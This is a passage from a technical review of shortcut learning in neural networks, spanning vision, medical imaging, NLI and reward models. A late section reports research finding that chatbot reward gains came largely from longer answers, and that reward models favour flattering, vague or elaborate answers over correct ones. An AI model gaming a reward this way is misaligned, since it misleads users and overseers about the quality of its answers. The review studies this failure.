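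Blanking out the shortcut can also mislead. When the shortcut is a zero or a one in the upper half of the image, a network may treat an empty upper half as a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero, instead of using the lower half. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore probed the activations as well as testing with the upper half removed.

### Where retraining the last layer falls short

A new last layer can only combine the features that earlier layers compute. Standard networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues used classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images whose textures had been replaced raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Much of what the fully trained network used was either absent from the original network's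 activations or not in a form a linear layer could use.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions were photographed with a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones were. To test the missing combination, they pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

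| Group | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but their worst group is the one on which the original network was least accurate. The retrained network is least accurate on a different group, benign lesions without a patch, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

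The figures also cast doubt on how much the patches had misled the original network, since it was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without patches. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining set was balanced, so much of the change may reflect the network becoming more likely to classify any lesion as malignant. After retraining, the network was more accurate on images with patches than on those without in both classes, which wouldn't happen if it treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Perhaps the new layer had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

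Le and colleagues also mapped where in the image each unit responded. Some units responded only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and the new layer gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third type responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. The new layer kept some of these mixed units, and changing a mixed unit's weight can't remove its response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion. Other units might cancel the response to the patch, but only if they carry the right information.

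Retraining should therefore work best when core and shortcut features occupy separate units, as some did in the simulations of the XOR model. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scored how much individual units in convolutional networks and vision transformers depend on spurious features. It found that real networks separate core and shortcut features only partly, to a degree that varies with the architecture. It concludes that the assumptions behind existing remedies are incomplete.

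### Blocking the strongest directions

Retraining the last layer failed on MNIST-CIFAR when the digit perfectly predicted the label. David Yunis revisited this case in a 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, and found networks that use the photographs, but they were not trained in the ordinary way.

The method rests on the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

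$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each part responds to one input pattern $v_j$ and passes it on along $u_j$ with strength $\sigma_j$. Yunis treats the parts with the largest $\sigma_j$ as the network's most important features. After training a four-layer network normally, he collected the three strongest input patterns in each layer as the columns of a matrix V. He then restarted training from new weights and removed those patterns from every update:

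$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

Each further round blocked three more patterns per layer, so later networks had to fit the same labels using directions that earlier ones had not used.

In the first round, swapping each digit for one from the other class produced almost 100% error, while swapping the photographs made no difference. The two strongest patterns in the first layer detected digits and responded little to the photographs. In later rounds, the detectors picked out finer curves in the digits. Eventually the networks began to use the photographs, and swapping them caused errors on more than 60% of images. Error on ordinary validation images also rose, although the networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. When Yunis flattened each weight matrix into one long vector before blocking directions, the networks still did not use the photographs.

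This is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose ordinary networks ignored the photographs just as the first-round network did. The spectral method adds evidence that a network can learn the photographs from the same data and labels once it can no longer use easier features. The value $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly a layer passes on a pattern, which may differ from how much the pattern affects the answer, as the work on activation variance shows.

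Yunis also probed the middle layers, pooling the activations of five networks at a time, but the results are weaker evidence than the swap tests. The probes distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones. That 4.2-point gain is about the size of the 3.9-point spread between late runs. The comparison also doesn't include an untrained network, so the 65.1% doesn't establish that the early networks had learned anything about the photographs.

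### When a network has no room

Some features are missing because the network has too few units to hold them all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a small network that squeezes n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b), \qquad L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

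The importance $I_i$ determines how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. It resembles a coefficient in the target rather than an amplitude in the input, since every feature has the same range. One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important and dropped the other 15, which together account for only 17% of the total importance. As features became sparse (usually zero), the network stored more than five by letting them share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

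A case with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network can give the features opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1. If only one is active, the ReLU removes the false signal for the other, and the network reconstructs both perfectly. If both are active, each is off by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected squared error of p²/6 per feature. Alternatively, the network can store one feature exactly and always output the average for the other, whose expected squared error is then p/3 − p²/4.

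If the second feature has importance I and the first has importance 1, sharing is better than dropping the second when

$$\frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6} < I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, the network represents the second feature if its importance is above about 0.06. At p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. If both features are always active, representing both is worse than representing only one, even when they are equally important. The network can therefore keep a rare feature of low importance but drop a common one of the same importance.

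A network that drops a feature for lack of room still neglects it compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor, but a wider network would keep the feature, whereas width alone did not help with the noisy slabs. The toy model reconstructs its inputs, while a classifier needs to keep only what helps predict the label, so the importance levels at which the toy model drops features don't carry over to real networks.

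### Why heatmaps are a poor test

People often use attribution methods to find out what a network uses. These methods score each pixel by its influence on the output and display the scores as a heatmap. If the shortcut is bright and the core feature is dark, the heatmap seems to show that the network neglects the core feature. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores follow what a network has learned.

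They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. In the third, it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.92 on test data with the same watermark pattern, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both tests.

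Five popular attribution methods barely detected this difference. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance they gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the network.

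A bright patch on a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on a shortcut. The opposite error matters more for weak features, because a faint feature could receive a low score and still determine the answer. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received much less importance when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers instead of large ones, even though this change loses no information about the picture. They did not test a faint core feature directly.

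Le and colleagues mapped individual units in the skin-lesion networks with class activation mapping, which was not one of the five methods, and they warn that such maps may be inaccurate. A more direct check on a supposedly mixed unit would be to add and remove the patch on the same lesion, record how the unit's activation changes, and then hold that activation fixed to see whether the diagnosis still changes.

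## What do image, medical and language models show?

Researchers rarely know the best possible predictor for photographs, X-rays or text, so evidence that a model neglects useful features has to be indirect, such as a second model that predicts more accurately from the same data. Most of the best-known studies measure only how much a model relies on shortcuts.

### Texture and shape in photographs

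Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape or their surface. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant. Four networks trained on ImageNet and a group of human observers then sorted 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images into 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that matched one of the two sources:

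$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks had correctly classified every source image, so difficulty recognizing the original pictures does not explain their lower scores.

One explanation for the reliance on texture is that local detail is often enough for the training task. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches and can't use the patches' arrangement. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, such a network had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. When the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture uninformative, the figure was 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the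 repainted images reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

The architecture can therefore learn shape, but texture also predicts ordinary ImageNet labels well. A network that follows texture when the two conflict is relying on texture, not necessarily neglecting shape. One small hint of neglect comes from a network trained on both versions of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ordinary one. It classified 76.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for standard training. The extra training and more varied images could account for a difference of that size.

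### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds. Repainting the images transfers colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. The texture also covers the background, so it occupies more of the picture than the object does. The human observers answered by clicking icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

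Their alternative is to suppress one feature and see how much accuracy survives. They chose 50 ImageNet pictures for each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- Cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape.
- Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well.
- A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, reduces texture.
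- Converting the picture to grey removes colour.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
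| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but little more than a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. Modern training greatly reduced ResNet-50's dependence on local shape, but EfficientNet and MobileNet remained dependent on it. The results for CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, were closest to those for people.

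The columns are harder to compare because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A network that used both features equally might therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling.

Suppressing a feature shows whether a network can perform well without it, while putting two features in conflict shows which one the network follows. If texture and shape usually agree, a network could follow texture whenever they disagree and still use shape to classify smoothed pictures accurately. High accuracy without texture therefore doesn't rule out a preference for it.

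The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a picture of many bottles side by side counts as a "bottle texture" even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would class some of that information as local shape. Their result is still evidence against the idea that standard networks use only tiny surface patterns. The pieces in a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them leaves such patterns intact, yet the basic ResNet-50 failed on most of the shuffled pictures.

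The preferred feature also varied with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. Disrupting shape reduced performance most on the photographs, while removing colour reduced it for most of the medical models. Reducing texture did the most damage on aerial images, where fields and housing estates look like textures. The claim that convolutional networks prefer texture, or shape, is therefore too broad.

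### A second critique of cue conflict

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When people had to name the texture, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available as answers, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. With only a limited set of answers allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape-bias formula gives 16% for the first pair of averages and 40% for the second, so the score depends heavily on which answers the test permits.

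Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising shapes. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem by storing the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits. The networks' accuracy fell, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On a new set of images, they became worse at recognising both shape and texture.

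The new set has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes are easy to identify by shape, such as an hourglass, and ten by texture, such as brain coral. Each image shows only the relevant feature, and the score depends on how high the correct class ranks among the network's guesses. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old one.

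This supports the view that the old test overstated the bias, but the new test isn't a direct replacement. No image in the new set contains two conflicting features, so the test measures how well a network recognises each feature alone. A network could recognise hourglasses and coral equally well and still label an hourglass made of coral as coral. The measured balance between shape and texture also depends on which classes the researchers picked.

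None of the three image tests establishes that networks neglect predictive features. Their results differ on how much standard networks rely on texture, and none compares that reliance with that of the best predictor for ImageNet. Kim and colleagues find that, among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that recognised both features better were also more accurate on ordinary images. That could be because some networks underused one feature, but it could also be because the better networks were better at everything.

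### Frequency shortcuts

Networks can also rely on patterns that people would struggle to notice. When an image is written as a sum of waves, the low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and the high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They removed one frequency at a time from the images in a class, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most. They then filtered every test image to keep only those frequencies.

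A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes recognised 80% of zebras after the images were filtered to keep only 5% of their frequencies. It also labelled 12% of the other filtered images as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. Training on repainted images, which encourages networks to use shape, removed the zebra shortcut but produced another. That network recognised 98% of the filtered Siamese cats but also mistook 55% of the other filtered images for Siamese cats.

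These shortcuts could also be high frequencies. In a synthetic task with four classes, the network learned the most distinctive class first, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies. In the sine-wave regressions of Rahaman and colleagues, by contrast, networks fitted low frequencies first. A network doing regression has to reproduce every frequency, while a classifier only has to find something that separates the classes.

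Wang and colleagues also argue that the zebra shortcut kept the network from learning the animal's shape. They tested this by showing it drawings, sculptures and other depictions of horses and counting "zebra" as the correct answer. The network gave that answer 3% of the time, compared with an average of 37% correct over ten classes tested with such substitutes. This test seems unfair, because stripes are what distinguish a zebra from a horse. The network relied heavily on stripes, but if stripes are enough to identify zebras in the training data, neglecting shape did not make its predictions worse.

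In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) later extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They sampled large blocks of frequencies, kept those that gave the lowest loss, and divided them into smaller blocks. This took 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 for testing frequencies one by one. Two ResNets and two transformers could each recognise some classes from about 5% of the spectrum.

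The models recognized these classes better than others on newly collected photographs, on images with added noise or blur, and under a simple adversarial attack. They recognized them worse on paintings, cartoons and toys, which change the texture. A set of frequencies can therefore be a shortcut in one setting and a dependable feature in another. The transformer that relied most on small sets of frequencies was also more accurate on corrupted images (57.7%) than a ResNet-50 (48.9%) with nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

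The strongest case in the 2025 study was the class "window screen", for which the ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original images but 94% of the filtered ones. This gain could mean that the network had a good feature that it failed to use on full images, or only that filtering makes everything look like a window screen. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the search counted how many true window screens the network recognised but not how many other images it would also call window screens after the same filtering. The false Siamese cats in the earlier study show why both counts are needed.

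### When removing information improves accuracy

The clearest evidence of neglect in natural images comes from tasks that depend on fine detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied microscope images of tissue, images of fabric and types of ground, and the detection of AI-generated images. They removed the lowest spatial frequencies from both the training and test images and trained networks from scratch. Accuracy on familiar data rose by up to 10%. For colorectal tissue, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%.

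This allows a comparison with the best predictor even though nobody knows what that predictor is. Let P(x) be image x with its slow waves removed. A predictor that receives x can always remove the waves itself, so

$$\max_g \Pr\big[g(x)=y\big] \;\ge\; \max_h \Pr\big[h(P(x))=y\big].$$

If a network can reach 88% accuracy from P(x), the best possible predictor must reach at least 88% from x. Apart from sampling error, the original network was therefore at least four points below the best possible accuracy on its own distribution. A shortage of data does not fully explain this gap, since the second network had the same examples with less information in each. Shah and colleagues had found a comparable shortfall in synthetic data with their noisy slabs.

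Şirin and colleagues also removed individual frequency bands from the test images. Networks trained on full images lost most of their accuracy without a few of the lowest-frequency bands. Networks trained without those bands relied more evenly on finer detail. The original networks therefore showed both failures, because they relied on gradual variations such as shading and camera effects and underused finer patterns that could have helped them classify more images correctly.

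The reason is less certain. The slow waves may have removed the training signal for everything else. But the researchers also normalised each version of the data by its own mean and standard deviation. Slow waves carry most of an image's energy, so removing them and then rescaling should have increased the amplitude of the fine detail. The benefit could come from less competition, greater amplitude, or both. Amplifying the fine detail while leaving the slow waves in place would help separate these explanations.

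The effect depended on the task. Removing slow waves raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, whose ordinary objects have recognisable shapes, and lowered it by about one point on galaxies and satellite images. Models for those last two tasks still became more robust to corrupted images. Fog, which mainly alters slow waves, had reduced accuracy on texture-based tasks by as much as 70%, and removing slow waves recovered up to 40%. Models relied more on slow waves at lower resolution. Shrinking pictures of the ground from 224 to 56 pixels across raised the contribution of the slowest band from 28% to 47%.

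Large pretrained models gave mixed results. Şirin and colleagues froze each model and trained a new last layer on its activations. On ground types, removing slow waves improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, left the larger DINOv3's roughly unchanged at first, and sharply reduced CLIP's. They attributed CLIP's drop to a heavy bias towards slow waves. But CLIP had learned from unfiltered pictures and could not adapt its inner layers, so the unfamiliar input alone may explain the drop. Of two models pretrained on tissue images, Hibou-L reached 90% and CONCH 82%. The small ResNet trained on filtered images beat CONCH and came close to Hibou-L.

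### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning in medical models became widely known through *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

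A standard image network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

The network could easily have detected which hospital an image came from. A separate network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but did not need them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

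Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
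| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals and the worse they tended to do elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on the hospital, because only its connection to the disease changed. As in Colored MNIST, relying on it was rational given the training data. In the most unequal group, ranking by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.76, so the best predictor for those data would use it.

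Evidence that the networks neglected signs of pneumonia is weaker. The pooled network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained on each source separately. If it had ignored the lungs and relied on identifying the hospital, it should have done badly on these tests, because patients within one source all share the same hospital identity. The pooled network had more training images, which might have hidden a small loss from neglecting signs of pneumonia, but it could clearly still detect the disease.

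The Indiana column shows the opposite pattern. An AUC of 0.641, compared with 0.732, suggests that the network learned less about the disease itself from the most unequal training group. The network may instead have responded to differences among the Indiana images that happened to resemble differences between the original hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the estimates are too imprecise to choose between these explanations.

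### Faint signs and treated patients

Zech and colleagues warned of a case closer to neglect of a weak feature. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and on an X-ray it may appear only as a thin line. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, which is much easier to see. A network trained on X-rays of treated patients could learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have not yet received one.

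Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) report in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that a network trained to detect pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.94 in patients treated with a chest tube and 0.77 in those without one. The network evidently relied on tubes or on something that accompanies them. Untreated cases may also be smaller and harder to diagnose, so whether the network neglected the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung depends on how visible that line was.

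A useful test would vary the size of the pneumothorax and compare the network with the best possible predictor on the same images. According to *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), it had been unclear whether size, as measured on a CT scan, affects detection by such software on ordinary X-rays. Lower accuracy on small pneumothoraces would not by itself show that the network neglects weak features, because a small pneumothorax leaves less evidence in the image and even the best predictor would detect it less reliably.

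Editing an X-ray gives more control than comparing X-rays from different patients. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to an X-ray while leaving the rest of the anatomy mostly unchanged. Two radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers gave the original and edited images to four current X-ray models: two versions of TorchXRayVision, and the larger Ark+ and ELIXR-B.

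Adding one disease changed the models' predictions for all the others tested. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. This shows that newer and larger medical models continue to use one disease as a clue to another.

Not all of that change is a mistake. The generator often added an unrequested enlarged heart, in 35% to 50% of cases for most diseases and in 92% when the requested disease was fluid in the lungs. Some diseases occur together, so a predictor that could not clearly detect a second disease would be right to raise its estimate for that disease when the first is present. The rise in the hernia score after fluid was added is harder to defend, since fluid is not itself a sign of a hernia.

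Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on both real and edited images. On the NIH test images, its AUC was 0.901 for fluid in the lungs and 0.922 for a hernia, compared with 0.766 and 0.820 for a standard model trained only on the real images. The standard model therefore performed well below what the images allow, which is evidence of neglect on familiar data. But the edited images contained information from a generator trained on other X-rays, so the standard model may have lacked the data to learn those signs. The gains were smaller on images from other hospitals, and for lung masses one of the two external tests showed a slight loss.

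Some shortcuts are hard to find by blocking parts of the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different regions of medical images and measured how well networks could still diagnose disease. The results were strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions of chest X-rays, but accuracy showed no sign of a shortcut in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye. According to the study, an explanation method can highlight the correct region while the network uses the wrong feature within it, and blocking whole regions does not solve this problem either.

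### Word overlap and sentence patterns

Language models can also rely on easy features. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. They used templates to generate 30,000 test pairs for which this rule was right half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second.

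Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models, appeared to follow the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. On test pairs with complete word overlap, they were almost always right when the first sentence did imply the second, but usually scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when it did not. Training on MultiNLI had encouraged this rule. Among the training pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, giving it a predictivity of 0.89 on those pairs.

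This is evidence that the model relied on word overlap and neglected grammar, because grammar indicates the correct label even when word overlap is misleading, and the training set contained some examples of this. The neglect is harder to measure, since many of the test sentences used constructions that were rare in MultiNLI. BERT's performance improved greatly when McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data, so the model could learn the distinction.

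A follow-up by McCoy, Min and Linzen, *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Models with the same architecture and training data can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on word overlap, and an ordinary test would barely distinguish them.

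More recent language models can confuse the form of a question with its subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sequences of parts of speech that occur often in one subject area. A model that has seen many questions like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but is meaningless. The researchers produced the effect in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters by training them on synthetic data. They also found it in existing versions of OLMo 2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o.

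Answering a meaningless question shows reliance on the pattern, or perhaps just on the word "Paris", but it can't show neglect because there is no correct answer to miss. Meaningful questions provide better evidence, because models often got them wrong after the researchers rephrased them in a different grammatical pattern without changing their meaning or answer. The models knew enough to answer the original wording, so the failure lay in how they used the meaning of the new one. Developers have since replaced all three models, and these results don't show whether the newer ones make the same mistake.

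### Reward models that favour length and style

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The reward model may learn to score answers by their length and formatting, which are easy to see, instead of their correctness, which can be harder to judge.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the increase in reward during this kind of training came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from learned reward models, so length can largely stand in for quality in such training. Some preference for length may still be justified, because if people usually choose the more detailed answer, the best predictor of their choices will take length into account.

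*RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one with a subtle error, each written in several styles. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, the leading models chose correctly only 46.6% of the time on average. Style must have influenced them, since a model that ignored it and could not detect the errors would have scored 50%. But this result alone doesn't show whether the models failed to detect the errors or detected them and gave them too little weight. Comparing the same answers in matching styles helps distinguish the two, because a model that detects the error there has the information it needs to choose correctly when the styles differ.

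In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues repeated the comparison with other surface features. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or more full of jargon, and preference models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the scores of a strong reward model (+0.36). This is stronger evidence that models rely on the wrong features than a preference for length alone would be, though the people who judged these answers were not necessarily those whose choices had trained the model.

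## What happens when the data change, and when is neglect harmless?

As with Colored MNIST, a fall in accuracy on new data does not always mean that training went wrong. Suppose a shortcut matches the label 95% of the time and a core feature matches it 90% of the time. If the two classes are equally common and the features' errors are independent, the best predictor adds up the evidence as log-odds:

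$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid s)}{P(y=-1\mid s)} = \sum_i s_i\,\log\frac{\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the label that feature i indicates (+1 or −1) and $\rho_i$ is its predictivity. The shortcut has a weight of 2.94 and the core feature 2.20, so the best predictor follows the shortcut whenever they disagree and is right 95% of the time on familiar data. If the shortcut becomes random, the predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, although the core feature alone would still give 90%.

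If the core feature is right 98% of the time, its log-odds weight is 3.89 and the best predictor follows it instead. Accuracy then stays at 98% when the shortcut becomes random, but the predictor's confidence is wrong. It is 99.9% when the features agree and 72% when they disagree, and it should now be 98% in both cases. A network that followed the shortcut would lose 3 percentage points of accuracy on familiar data and 48 on the new data. Some reliance on a shortcut is therefore statistically correct, and only the excess is a failure of learning.

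D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a failure structural when even the best predictor for the training data would use the same shortcut. One of their examples is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the photograph lacks, so the best predictor would use them too.

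### Why networks use a shortcut they do not need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied the unjustified kind in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their tasks, the core features fully determine the label, and the shortcut is a separate input that takes only two values in training.

In the simplest task, one core input always equals the label, and a shortcut equals the label with probability p. The maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut zero weight, however large p is. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for other causes of shortcut reliance in real data and found two.

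They call the first a geometric skew. In real data the core feature is spread over many inputs, and separating more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this growth on handwritten digits but did not explain it, though they suspect that larger samples contain more hard examples. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the size of the weights needed to classify every example by core features alone, and $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ the size needed for only the minority that contradicts the shortcut. If the minority is small, it takes less weight to use the shortcut for the majority and the core features for the rest. For shortcut values of ±1, the weight on the shortcut satisfies

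$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}-1.$$

If the ratio of the minority's norm to the full norm is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the shortcut lowers an example's margin from 1 to −0.6 or lower. If the ratio is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero. For ratios in between, the bounds are loose. The argument resembles that of Puli and colleagues, but it works without a large shortcut or separate noise inputs.

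The second cause, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. In the two-input task, one can solve gradient flow exactly for the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. From zero weights and with shortcut values of ±1,

$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

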